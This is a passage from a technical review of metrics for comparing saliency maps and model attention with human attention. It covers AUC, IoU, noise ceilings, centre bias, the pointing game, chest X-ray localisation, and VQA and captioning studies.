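An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. When only a heatmap is available, the evaluator has to decide which patches count as fixated. In the example, the AUC is 0 if only patch 1 counts, because every other patch has a higher model score. It is 0.50 if patches 1 and 2 count, and 0.67 if patches 1 to 3 count.

Intersection over union (IoU) turns both maps into regions, usually by keeping the highest-scoring patches, and divides the area the regions share by the area they cover together:

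$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The top two patches are 1 and 2 in the human map and 2 and 3 in the model map. The two sets share one of their three distinct patches, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.33. The IoU is 0.50 with the top three patches and 0 with only the top patch, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off.

The table below gives all six scores for the example, counting the top two human patches as fixated. The third column uses the sharpened model map, whose scores are squared.

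| Measure | Model map | Sharpened map | What the measure ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.14 | 0.14 | how peaked either map is |
| Pearson | -0.05 | 0.09 | whether the model missed a region or added one |
| KL divergence (lower is better) | 0.57 | 1.13 | how the model spreads its scores over places with no human attention |
| NSS | -0.04 | 0.07 | which unfixated places have high scores |
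| AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 | the size of the scores, as opposed to their order |
| IoU | 0.33 | 0.33 | all differences in score within the regions and outside them |

Sharpening the map improved its Pearson and NSS scores, worsened its KL divergence, and did not affect its scores on the other three metrics. All six metrics also ignore how far a highlighted region is from the correct one, so a model that highlights the patch next to the right one scores no higher than a model that highlights the opposite corner, unless blurring has made the regions overlap.

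Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, show that this conflict remains even for a perfect predictor. They invented a distribution of fixations so that they knew the right answer, and drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations from it. They then scored five maps derived from that distribution. Each map came first only on the measures it was built for. NSS is highest for the distribution itself, while Pearson and KL divergence are best for a copy with the same blur as the human heatmap. Any map that ranks locations in the right order gets the best AUC.

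Their remedy is to have each gaze-prediction model output a probability for every location and then derive a separate map for each measure. When they did this for six models, the models ranked in the same order on all seven measures they used. The remedy does not work for most saliency maps for classifiers, because a gradient or a Grad-CAM score is not a probability, so there is no principled way to decide how sharp or blurred the map should be. That choice can change the results. Blurring the attention maps of Christian and colleagues' four captioning models raised every model's score.

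### The noise ceiling

Two people's maps of the same image differ, so a rank correlation of 0.24 between a model's map and a human map may be better than it sounds. The noise ceiling is the agreement between one person or group and another, and researchers use it as the highest score they can fairly expect of a model. Dividing a model's correlation by the ceiling gives its normalised agreement.

One way to compute the ceiling is to compare pairs of people, as Das and colleagues did for VQA-HAT and Christian and colleagues for gaze.

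The other way is to split the participants at random into two halves, average the maps within each half, correlate the two averages, and repeat with new splits. Fel and colleagues computed their ClickMe figure this way. Bylinskii and colleagues extended this approach with gaze data from 39 viewers. They used groups of 1 to 19 people to predict other groups of the same size, fitted a curve to the scores, and extrapolated it to an infinite number of viewers. The limit for AUC was 0.92, so even a perfect model would not reach 1 on their images.

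Christian and colleagues' best model had a raw correlation of 0.243 with gaze in the task of saying what a person in the picture was paying attention to. As a share of each ceiling, that number looks very different:

| Ceiling | What the researchers correlated | Value | 0.243 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues, a person's attention | two viewers | 0.272 | 89% |
| Christian and colleagues, whole scene | two viewers | 0.248 | 98% |
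| VQA-HAT | two workers | 0.623 | 39% |
| ClickMe | two halves of the players | 0.66 | 37% |

Only the first row is a real result, because the model was scored on that task and against those people. The other rows show how much the percentage changes with the denominator. VQA-HAT and the gaze study both compare individuals, so the number of people per map does not explain the gap between 0.623 and 0.272. The gap probably comes mainly from how attention was recorded. VQA-HAT workers rubbed over whole regions to convey an answer they already knew, which leaves broad and fairly predictable patches. A single viewer's fixations are scattered points. Das and colleagues also compared maps on a coarse 14 by 14 grid, while Christian and colleagues used 256 by 256 pixels.

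A ceiling from pairs of people is also lower than the best possible score. One person's map is a noisy record of what people in general attend to, so comparing two people includes the noise of both, while a perfect model would add none. In classical test theory, the highest correlation between a noisy measurement and the true value is the square root of the measurement's reliability. The reliability for one viewer is about 0.272, so a perfect model would score about 0.52, and the model's 0.243 is 47% of that. The 89% therefore means only that the model predicted a viewer's gaze nearly as well as another viewer did.

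Split halves need a similar correction, because each half contains only half of the people and its average is noisier than the average of everyone. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which deals with people's ratings of images and not with attention maps, gives a full recipe. It splits 25 raters into groups of 12 and 13, twenty times over, and averages the correlations. It then applies the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the reliability of the whole group from the correlation $r$ between its halves, and takes the square root:

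$$\text{ceiling} = \sqrt{\frac{2r}{1+r}}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.66 gives a corrected ceiling of 0.89, so a model that reaches the uncorrected ceiling of 0.66 would still have room to improve.

Group size strongly affects agreement. If viewers differ only through independent noise, a more general version of the formula predicts that the averages of two groups of 13 people from the gaze study would correlate at about 0.83, compared with 0.272 for two individuals. A model's raw score would also rise if researchers compared the model with a group average, so the ceiling and the model's score have to come from the same kind of human map. Christian and colleagues follow this rule, comparing individuals with individuals for rank correlation and using averaged maps with split-half ceilings for five other measures.

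### Centre bias

People look at the middle of a picture more than at its edges, whatever the picture shows. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and viewers in the lab tend to look there anyway. The bias is weaker in the VQA-HAT maps than in the Judd model's predicted fixations. Das and colleagues found a correlation with an artificial central map of 0.458 for the VQA-HAT maps and 0.877 for the Judd model.

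Any map that favours the middle will therefore agree with people to some extent, even if it has nothing to do with the image. Bylinskii and colleagues measured the effect on 300 photographs:

| Map used as the prediction | Pearson | NSS | AUC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite number of viewers (extrapolated) | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.92 | 0 |
| One viewer, predicting the others | 0.53 | 1.65 | 0.80 | 6.19 |
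| Fixed blob in the middle | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| People's fixations on a different photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 6.12 |
| Flat map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

The blob has an AUC of 0.78 without using any information about the photograph, well above the chance level of 0.5 and almost level with a real viewer (0.80). On KL divergence, it scores far better than the real viewer, whose map is near zero in many places where others looked. Chance is therefore too weak a baseline, and readers of a study that leaves out the blob's score can't tell how much of the agreement depends on the image. Christian and colleagues included a baseline that also ignores the image, the average of people's fixations on all the other images. When people described the whole scene, it reached 94% of the ceiling, more than any model the team trained.

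Researchers can also try to remove the center bias. Das and colleagues dropped the human maps that correlated positively with a central map, and Christian and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measures the agreement that remains after accounting for the central map. Shuffled AUC takes its unfixated points from places where people looked in other images. Most of these are near the middle, so a central blob scores about 0.5.

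Corrections for center bias, such as shuffled AUC, can remove too much. If the object that matters is in the middle, both a person and a model may attend to it for good reason, and shuffled AUC will give a correct map a poor score. It seems better to report the uncorrected score alongside the score of a central blob, and to add a corrected score.

### Four measures for the same maps

Wang and Vallejo (2026), in *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, report four of these measures for one set of maps. Ten students wearing eye-tracking glasses looked at 33 scenes, such as streets and corridors, for ten seconds each. Wang and Vallejo averaged the ten heatmaps for each scene and compared them with maps from GPT-4o, a VLM made by OpenAI. Averaged over the 33 scenes, the results were:

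| Pearson | NSS | KL divergence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 0.988 | 1.766 | 0.806 |

Wang and Vallejo describe this as a meaningful level of alignment. The AUC is well above chance, but they do not report how a central blob scores on their scenes. In Bylinskii and colleagues' study, a central blob had an AUC of 0.78 and an NSS of 0.92, only slightly below GPT-4o's scores, and a better KL divergence (1.24). GPT-4o has a clear lead only on Pearson's correlation (0.515 against 0.38). The comparison is rough because the pictures and viewing times were different, and because Wang and Vallejo counted every pixel above a threshold in the human heatmap as fixated, which marks broader areas than individual fixations do. Still, much of the agreement could come from the middle of the picture. Wang and Vallejo also did not measure how well one group of their viewers predicted another, so there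 is no human ceiling to compare the scores with.

Three other VLMs went through the same procedure, and the ranking of the four models depended on the measure. Gemini Pro had the best Pearson correlation (0.571), NSS (1.131) and AUC (0.840) but the worst KL divergence (2.750). GPT-4o had the best KL divergence. Gemini Pro's results probably differed across measures because its maps had high scores in many of the places where people looked but very low scores in others. Either model could therefore have appeared closest to human gaze in a study that reported only one measure.

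Like Qwen's answers about where it would look, the maps in this study were fixation predictions, not saliency maps derived from anything inside the models. Wang and Vallejo prompted GPT-4o to act as an expert on visual saliency and predict where many observers would look during ten seconds of free viewing. GPT-4o replied with 20 to 25 weighted points, which a program drew as blurred discs. The prompt also asked for a "mild centre bias", so some of the agreement came from the instructions.

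## The pointing game and other tests against object outlines

Every measure in the last section needs a human attention map for each image. Boxes and outlines around objects are far more common, and they allow a simpler test. If a saliency map explains why a classifier labeled an image "dog", the map's highest point should fall on the dog. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) turned this idea into the pointing game, which researchers still use to compare saliency methods.

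### How the game works

One round uses one image and one category of object that annotators have marked in it.

1. The researcher names the category, say "dog", and computes the saliency map for the classifier's "dog" score, whether or not the classifier would have predicted a dog.
2. A program finds the highest point of the map.
3. The round is a hit if that point lies on any marked dog or within 15 pixels of one. Otherwise it is a miss.
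4. Each category's accuracy is its share of hits, and the final score is the average over all $C$ categories:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c+\text{misses}_c}$$

The pointing game tests an image with three marked categories three times, with a new map for each category. Zhang and colleagues used everyday photographs: the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC07, which come with boxes, and 40,137 validation images of COCO, which come with outlines of 80 kinds of object. COCO alone required about 116,000 maps.

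Only a map's maximum counts, so the map does not have to cover the object. Zhang and colleagues wanted a test that needs little processing of the maps, so that very different kinds of map could be compared fairly. The 15-pixel margin serves the same purpose. Class activation maps, the forerunners of Grad-CAM, were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. When such a map is stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 pixels, and the peak can land just outside a small object because the grid is coarse. The margin helps small objects much more than large ones. It turns a target 10 pixels square into one about 40 pixels square, with 16 times the area, but makes much less difference to a target that fills half the picture.

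Averaging over categories gives rare and common categories equal weight, and it can be misleading on small samples. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, noticed that TorchRay, a software package that several later papers use for the pointing game, counts a category with no images in the sample as 0%. Grad-CAM scored 48.9% on the first 100 images of COCO and 57.1% on the first 1,000, and they attribute this kind of gap mainly to the missing categories.

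If a cat fills most of the picture, the highest point of almost any map will fall on it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report scores on a "difficult" subset, in which the objects of the named category cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

In the six-patch example from the last section, suppose the object covers patches 1 to 3. The model map is highest on patch 2, so it scores a hit, and 60% of its total lies on the object. The mismatch on patch 1, which lowered the rank correlation to 0.14, does not affect the result because patches 1 and 2 are both on the object. If the object covered only patch 1, the same map would miss, and 5% of its total would lie on the object.

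### The scores of 2016

Zhang and colleagues tested two of their own maps. Their method, Excitation Backprop, starts at the output for the named category and passes a probability backwards through the network, layer by layer, along positive connections only. Each unit receives a share that depends on its activation and the strength of the connection. Adding up the shares at each position in a chosen layer gives the plain map.

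In a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. The contrastive map corrects this by subtracting the map for an artificial "non-elephant" output, whose connections have the opposite sign, and keeping only the values above zero.

The scores below, in percent, are for GoogleNet, the network on which most methods did best.

| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
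|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| Class activation map | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation Backprop, plain | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row gives the score for always pointing at the centre of the image. On VOC07 this hits the named object 69.5% of the time, so a score in the seventies is a modest result there. The gap between the centre baseline and a good map is wider on the difficult subset and on COCO. The contrastive map's lead over the next best method is also larger on the difficult images, at about ten points in both collections.

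LRP, which also passes the category's score backwards through the network, fell below the centre in one case, scoring 68.1% on VOC07 with an older network, CNN-S. A reader who saw only that figure could easily take it for a respectable result. On COCO, LRP with CNN-S beat the centre by 32.5% to 27.7%, so its maps did contain some information about where objects were.

### Drawing a box reverses the ranking

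Zhang and colleagues also used their maps to draw boxes on about 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with its main object. They kept the pixels whose score exceeded a multiple of the map's average and drew the tightest box around them. A box counted as an error if its IoU with the annotators' box was below 0.5. For each method, they used the multiple that had worked best on a separate set of images.

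The plain map had the lowest error of the seven methods compared, at 38.7% of images. The gradient map had an error of 41.6% and the class activation map 48.1%. The contrastive map, which had won the pointing game, had the second-highest error at 57.0%, just below LRP at 57.8%.

Zhang and colleagues explain that the contrastive map usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. If that part is an elephant's head, the peak counts as a hit, but a box around the head is too small. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the best multiple for the contrastive map was already zero, which keeps every pixel with a positive score.

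A classifier may well recognise elephants by their heads, in which case a faithful map would highlight only the head and do badly at drawing boxes around the whole animal. Another classifier may use the whole body. Neither test can show whether a map is faithful, because neither examines what the classifier used. They measure how well a map locates an object with one point or with a box, and a researcher who wants to locate objects can choose whichever suits the task.

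### Scoring more than the highest point

The pointing game discards the whole map except for its peak, which may be a stray pixel. The energy-based pointing game addresses this by using every score. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, defines it as the share of the map's total that falls inside the object's box:

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in O} m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

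Here $O$ is the set of pixels in the box and $m_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. The result is 60% for the six-patch model map, and squaring the scores to sharpen the map raises it to 72%. A flat map scores 50% because the object covers half the patches, so an energy score is hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are.

A box also contains background in its corners. *Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces the boxes with pixel-exact masks for this measure. For the pointing game, it takes the absolute value of every score before finding the maximum. The peak can then be the pixel that counts most strongly against the category, and it would be odd to count that as a hit.

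Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, found that pointing at the middle of the image did surprisingly well on ImageNet, whose photographs often show one prominent object. Their harder version of the pointing game keeps the highest-scoring pixels until they hold $p$ percent of the map's total, and counts a hit only if all of these pixels lie in the object's box. Repeating this for many values of $p$ gives a curve. Gu and Tresp (2020), in *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks*, used the same test and pointed out that it becomes the original game as $p$ approaches zero.

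This only partly fixes the problem. A map with a single bright pixel in the middle of the image would still get the same high score at every value of $p$. The curve penalises maps that spread beyond the object, whether or not they favour the centre.

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also describe a threshold curve, but they count each pixel above the threshold as a separate hit or miss and report the share of hits. If the three highest patches of the six-patch map remain, the result is a miss under Gu and colleagues' rule, because patch 4 lies outside the object, and two hits out of three under Iwana and colleagues' rule.

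Iwana and colleagues found that the highest-scoring method depended on the threshold. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient map, scored highest at thresholds below 67% of the positive pixels, and their own method scored highest from there on. Their baseline of random points scored nearly zero at every threshold. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, under which random points should score roughly the share of the image that the box covers. It would be consistent with Gu and colleagues' all-or-nothing rule, so it is unclear which rule produced the published curves.

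Applied to the six patches, laid out in a row with the object on the first three, the tests give these results:

| Test | Human map | Model map | Sharpened model map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
| Energy inside the object | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Largest $p$ that still gives a hit | 80% | 55% | 71% |
| IoU of a box around the top two patches | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU of a box around the top four patches | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

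Sharpening helps on the two tests that use the size of the scores. The result of the box test depends heavily on the cut-off. At the usual limit of 0.5, the model map succeeds with two patches and fails with four.

### Does a miss mean that the map is wrong?

Zhang and colleagues show two typical failures. In one, the map for a sink peaked on the faucet, and in the other, the classifier similarly confused ski poles with skis. They attribute these failures to the objects often appearing together, and write that the network's attention "falsely focuses" on the faucet. But if the classifier has learned to recognise sinks by their faucets, the map is correct and the miss is evidence of what the classifier relies on.

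Elsewhere in the same paper, they interpret such a mismatch this way. The map for the word "father" concentrated on a child, and they concluded that the classifier may depend strongly on a child being present to recognize a father. That map would also count as a miss in the pointing game.

The surroundings alone can even be enough for a prediction. *SUNY* (Xuan, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measures two kinds of importance. A region is necessary to the extent that removing it lowers the category's probability, and sufficient to the extent that keeping only that region preserves the probability. For a photograph that a classifier correctly labelled "dog-sled", the method marked the sled as necessary and the dog as sufficient. A map that peaked on the dog would miss the sled's outline, even though the dog alone could support the prediction.

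Sagemüller and Verdier argue that the misses may be the most informative cases, and conclude that the pointing game should not be the main criterion for a saliency method. They still defend using it because existing methods score high, which they take to mean that classifiers must base their decisions largely on the objects themselves, so a useful new method should come close to those scores.

This is a reasonable argument for treating a very low average as a warning sign, but it is weaker for a single image or for small differences between methods. Sagemüller and Verdier's own method scored 84.3% on 1,000 VOC07 images, against 90.5% for Grad-CAM. They think the extra misses might reflect greater sensitivity to unusual behaviour by the classifier, but the pointing game cannot test this.

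A map can also score high by highlighting whatever stands out. Gu and colleagues computed LRP maps for a network's three most probable categories and for ten categories picked at random, and the maps were almost identical. On an image with one object, such a map scores a hit even though it isn't specific to the named category. The difficult subset reduces the problem because every image in it contains a second category.

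Iwana and colleagues covered the patch at each saliency map's peak and measured how much the probability of the category it explained dropped. For the correct category, Guided Grad-CAM was among the best methods. For the second most probable category, it did worse than two methods designed to separate categories. Covering the peak of the LRP map raised the second category's probability, which suggests that the peak lay on the main object.

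### The classifier and the settings affect the score

The researcher supplies the category, so a classifier can be tested on an object it doesn't recognise. Zhang and colleagues saw this as an advantage because it leaves classification accuracy out of the comparison, but accuracy still has some effect. *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* (2019) reports that a standard VGG16 network gave some of the named categories very small scores. Such scores leave little for a map to explain, and they badly affected two methods that build their maps by optimising the score.

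Results for several networks show how much the classifier matters. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021), in *CAMERAS*, compared methods on all of VOC07:

| Map | VGG16 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Excitation Backprop, contrastive | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 |
| CAMERAS | 86.2 | 94.2 |

Jalwana and colleagues say their method gains more on ResNet50 because ResNet50 is the better classifier. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the gradient map did worse on ResNet50 and RISE hardly changed. They also describe their method as consistently superior, but RISE and Grad-CAM both score slightly higher on VGG16. The contrastive map trails Grad-CAM by almost seven points on one network and is level with it on the other. A ranking from one network may therefore not hold for another. Researchers can at least limit the comparison to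 images the classifier gets right, as Xuan and colleagues do.

Settings unrelated to the classifier also affect the score. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) found that enlarging the images raised the scores of many methods, and that many of the weaker methods gained a lot.

Sagemüller and Verdier report a bigger effect. Heavy smoothing pushed the peaks of some of their maps to the edge of the image, and one variant scored 52.4% on 100 VOC07 images, compared with 71.4% for always pointing at the centre. After they suppressed the scores near the borders, it reached 76.4%. The correction makes sense, but much of the gain comes from knowing that photographers rarely put objects at the edge. Sagemüller and Verdier add that several authors seem to have chosen their methods' settings by pointing score, which would make the score a poor independent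 check on the result.

The objection that the pointing game ignores everything except a map's maximum is easier to answer, because a researcher can add a measure that uses the whole map. Jalwana and colleagues suspect that the game's focus on the peak dates from a time when maps were too crude to judge in detail. Their alternative multiplies each pixel by its saliency score, runs the classifier on the result, and divides the probability of the correct category by the map's average score. A map does well if it keeps the classifier confident while highlighting little. This test needs no object outline, and it measures the classifier's response instead of the object's position.

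### Chest X-rays and the radiologist's score

In medicine, a saliency map that peaks away from the disease is concerning even if it is faithful, because the classifier may be using something other than the disease. Expert outlines are therefore more useful here than for everyday photographs. CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues (2022), scores both saliency maps and radiologists against expert outlines of the abnormalities. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of hits in the pointing game, and the overlap between regions.

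Including radiologists gives the scores a noise ceiling, which the pointing game on photographs lacks, and accounts for disagreement among doctors about where an abnormality begins and ends. *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* reports an average IoU of about 0.92 between the boxes that pairs of radiologists drew around the heart and lungs. This is an easy task, since the edges of the lungs are much clearer than those of many abnormalities. The radiologists also marked abnormalities with ellipses, and had to discuss some images on which their ellipses overlapped poorly.

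*MedicalPatchNet* uses the CheXlocalize data to compare several saliency methods with a self-explaining classifier. The radiologists had a substantially higher hit rate than the maps. Averaged over the ten conditions in CheXlocalize, the self-explaining classifier had a diagnostic AUC of 0.907, against 0.908 for a conventional network, EfficientNetV2-S. A gap in hit rate between their maps would therefore be hard to attribute to a difference in diagnostic performance.

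Overlap scores on X-rays need the same care as those based on boxes in photographs. The developers of *LMeRAN*, another chest X-ray classifier, turn its attention weights into a heatmap, keep the pixels above 0.4, and compute the IoU with doctors' annotations of the lesions. They take the result, together with experts' inspection of the maps, as confirmation that the model's features are valid and reliable. But the IoU depends on the cut-off, and a high overlap shows only that the attention weights were high on the lesion, not that the diagnosis depended on it.

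### Recent uses, and models that point for themselves

The pointing game is still in regular use. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) keeps the 15-pixel margin for the original reason, to compare coarse and detailed maps fairly. It also reports a second score, the share of the map's total saliency that falls inside the object's mask.

Recent papers disagree about what the scores measure. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and IoU as measures of fidelity (faithfulness) because they compare the map with ground-truth masks. *Explaining What Machines See* calls the pointing game human-centric. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports both the original and the energy-based game as measures of localisation accuracy. It measures faithfulness separately, by removing or revealing parts of the image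 in order of importance and recording how the model's output changes.

*PhaseWin* seems right to keep localization separate from faithfulness to the model, because a mask shows where an object is, not what the model used. For example, *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients* suggests that RISE may do well at the pointing game, but that its spread-out maps significantly lower its scores on tests that remove or reveal pixels.

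*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that current measures, including the pointing game, don't account for the user's question. Someone may want to know why the classifier predicted "husky", why it predicted "husky" rather than "wolf", or why it predicted "dog". These questions could have different answers in the same image, perhaps the fur for one and the shape of the ears for another. The pointing game counts a saliency map for any of them as a hit if the map peaks anywhere inside the animal's outline.

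With VLMs, researchers can also ask the model to point. It then outputs coordinates instead of a saliency map, so the object's outline is the correct answer. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) evaluates models on ten such tests and found that most of them scored only the share of predicted points that fell inside the target, while others scored only how much of the target the points covered. A model can do well on the first kind by giving one safe point, and on the second by scattering points everywhere. *PhysBrain 1.5* takes the harmonic mean of the two measures, $2PC/(P+C)$, where $P$ is the share of points inside the target and $C$ is the coverage. The contrastive and plain maps of 2016 swapped ranks between the pointing game and box drawing for a similar reason. The pointing game checks only whether the map's peak is inside the object, while drawing a box also requires the map to cover the object.

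## Human and model attention in visual question answering and captioning

An outline shows where an object is, but neither a question such as "What is the man eating?" nor a request for a caption names what to look for. Researchers studying VQA and captioning have therefore mostly compared models with human attention maps. Nearly all used the model's attention weights as its map, although those weights may not show what the model relied on.

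### The VQA-HAT comparison

Das and colleagues compared their sharpening maps with the attention weights of two VQA models. The Stacked Attention Network (SAN-2) has two successive attention layers. The Hierarchical Co-Attention network (HieCoAtt), which led the public VQA ranking at the time, produces three maps, based on the question's words, its phrases and the whole question. Neither model was trained to match human attention. Das and colleagues scaled every map to 14 by 14 patches, computed the rank correlation for each question, and averaged over the validation set. They then repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with an artificial central map.

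| Map | All human maps | Without centre-leaning human maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | not reported |
| SAN-2 | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, words | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrases | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, whole question | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Judd fixation model | 0.497 | -0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

Compared with random maps, a score of 0.264 suggests that the models had learned something about where to attend. But the best model reached only 42% of the agreement between people, while the Judd model reached 80% without seeing the question. By the first column alone, the Judd model's maps are a better guide to where people sharpened than the attention of the question-answering models.

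The second column reverses that ranking. The Judd model scores below zero, and HieCoAtt's whole-question map scores highest. Das and colleagues conclude that, once centre bias is discounted, attention that depends on the question matches human attention better than attention that does not. This is a fair reading of the whole-question map, but the test disadvantages the Judd model, because its maps strongly favour the centre and the filter keeps only images where people marked places away from it. A low score was therefore almost inevitable.

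The filter also cut the VQA models' scores by more than half, which suggests that much of their original agreement with the human maps came from the middle of the picture too. The remaining agreement is small, and there is no human ceiling to compare it with because Das and colleagues did not report how well people agreed with each other on the reduced set.

"Human Attention in Visual Question Answering" concluded that the models did not seem to look where people did. It also suggested that more accurate models might agree slightly better with people, because HieCoAtt was more accurate than SAN-2 (62.1% versus 58.9%) and its attention correlated more strongly with human attention (0.264 versus 0.249). That trend rests on two models, and HieCoAtt's word map scored slightly below SAN-2's map.

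Das and colleagues also point out that a human map is only one of many regions sufficient to answer the question. If people sharpen a cat to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", any larger region containing the cat would also be enough. The smallest necessary region is hard to define in pixels, because people can still answer after random pixels are blacked out. A model could therefore answer from the cat's tail while people sharpened its face, and get a poor score for a sensible map.

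### Attention when people answer correctly or wrongly

Chen and colleagues put people and models on one scale by scoring both against the objects that a question requires. For an attention map $A$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score for an object with box $B$ is

$$S(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{A(x)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Chen and colleagues score attention to an object by computing NSS over its box instead of over fixations. Each question consists of steps such as selecting an object, comparing two objects or reading an attribute. If a step needs only one of several objects, they use the highest score, and if it needs several, they average the scores.

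They tested four kinds of attention in a VQA model called UpDown. Two spread weight over a grid of patches, and two could weight only objects that a detector had found. The averages below treat the eight kinds of reasoning step equally.

| Attention | Range over the eight kinds of step | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered correctly | 2.26 to 4.17 | 3.09 |
| People who answered wrongly | 1.36 to 2.51 | 1.93 |
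| Models, weight on detected objects | 1.05 to 3.24 | 1.83 |
| Models, weight on grid patches | -0.17 to 0.73 | 0.23 |

Attention over grid patches barely favoured the relevant objects, which Chen and colleagues see as confirming the low scores on VQA-HAT. Attention over detected objects did about as well as people who got the answer wrong. Some of the gap between the two kinds of model attention arises because the score increases with the weight inside object boxes, and a model that can only choose among detected objects cannot put much weight on sky or grass.

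Chen and colleagues then correlated the attention score with success on each question. The correlation for people was positive for every kind of step, from 0.051 for filtering objects by an attribute to 0.329 for comparing objects. The correlation for grid attention was typically very low, and negative for some steps. They conclude that grid attention maps, which researchers often use to interpret models, do not reflect how the models reach their decisions.

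More accurate attention did not always come with better answers. The models' attention was most accurate on "query" steps, which ask for an attribute such as a colour, but their answers were worst there. Chen and colleagues blame the models' weaker recognition. The number of possible answers probably matters too, since a question that ends in a query can have dozens, while one that checks an attribute has two.

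They also tested models that compute attention several times before answering. One-second slices of gaze showed that people moved from the objects needed early in a question to those needed later. The models did not follow this order. In the stacked attention model, the first map already favoured the objects needed for the fourth step, and later maps added little. Two other designs consistently favoured the objects of the third or fourth step and ignored the early ones. A single averaged map would hide this difference between people and models.

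### Does human-like attention go with accuracy?

Sood and colleagues recorded gaze on the question as well as on the image, to test whether models' attention to the words resembles people's. They chose five models that had won or come second in the annual VQA competitions from 2017 to 2020. They trained each one twelve times from different random starting points, kept the nine most accurate versions, and averaged their results. They included MCAN in two forms, one with attention weights over a grid and the other with attention weights over detected regions.

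| Model | Accuracy | Rank correlation with gaze on the image | Rank correlation with gaze on the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid | 70.24% | 0.509 | -0.059 |
| MCAN, regions | 67.24% | 0.602 | -0.042 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | -0.132 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 |

The image correlations are about twice those on VQA-HAT, but the human maps here record gaze, while those in VQA-HAT record which parts of a blurred image people sharpened. Gaze is more concentrated near the center of the image than sharpening is, and a map with only a central spot has a correlation of 0.473 with gaze in this dataset. Among the four models that use regions, agreement with gaze on the image rose with accuracy, as Das and colleagues had suspected, but the most accurate model overall, the grid version of MCAN, had the lowest agreement. Agreement with gaze on the question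 shows no such trend, and the two most accurate models are among the three with negative correlations.

Because averages over a whole dataset can mask differences between questions, Sood and colleagues used a regression to predict how well a model scores on each question from how closely its attention agrees with human gaze on the question and image. For all five models, a correct answer was less likely when agreement on the text was lower. The same was true of agreement on the image for three of them. The link was by far the strongest for the grid version of MCAN (|t| = 8.32), even though its attention resembled human gaze least on average.

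Counting Pythia among the three models overstates the evidence for it. Its t-value for the image is 1.83, which is significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

Sood and colleagues conclude that making attention to text more human-like will improve the models. The regression does not establish this, because a short, plain question might lead a model both to weight the words as people do and to answer correctly. Establishing it would require an experiment that changes the attention and then measures accuracy.

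### Captioning

In captioning, the person or model decides what to mention. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (He, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2019) tracked the eye movements of five students as they looked at 1,000 photographs and described each one aloud in a sentence. The students looked at 96% of the objects they described, but described only 44% of the objects they looked at.

He and colleagues averaged a captioning model's attention weights over the words of its caption and compared the result with the students' fixations. They scored SalGAN, a fixation predictor trained on free-viewing data, in the same way, and it did better on both NSS (1.618 against 1.128) and shuffled AUC (0.677 against 0.622).

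As on VQA-HAT, a map made without any knowledge of the task was closer to human attention than the attention of a model doing the task. Centre bias explains less of the result here, since SalGAN has no built-in preference for the middle of the image and shuffled AUC discounts such a preference. A more important reason may be that captions usually describe the prominent things in a picture, which are what a free-viewing predictor finds.

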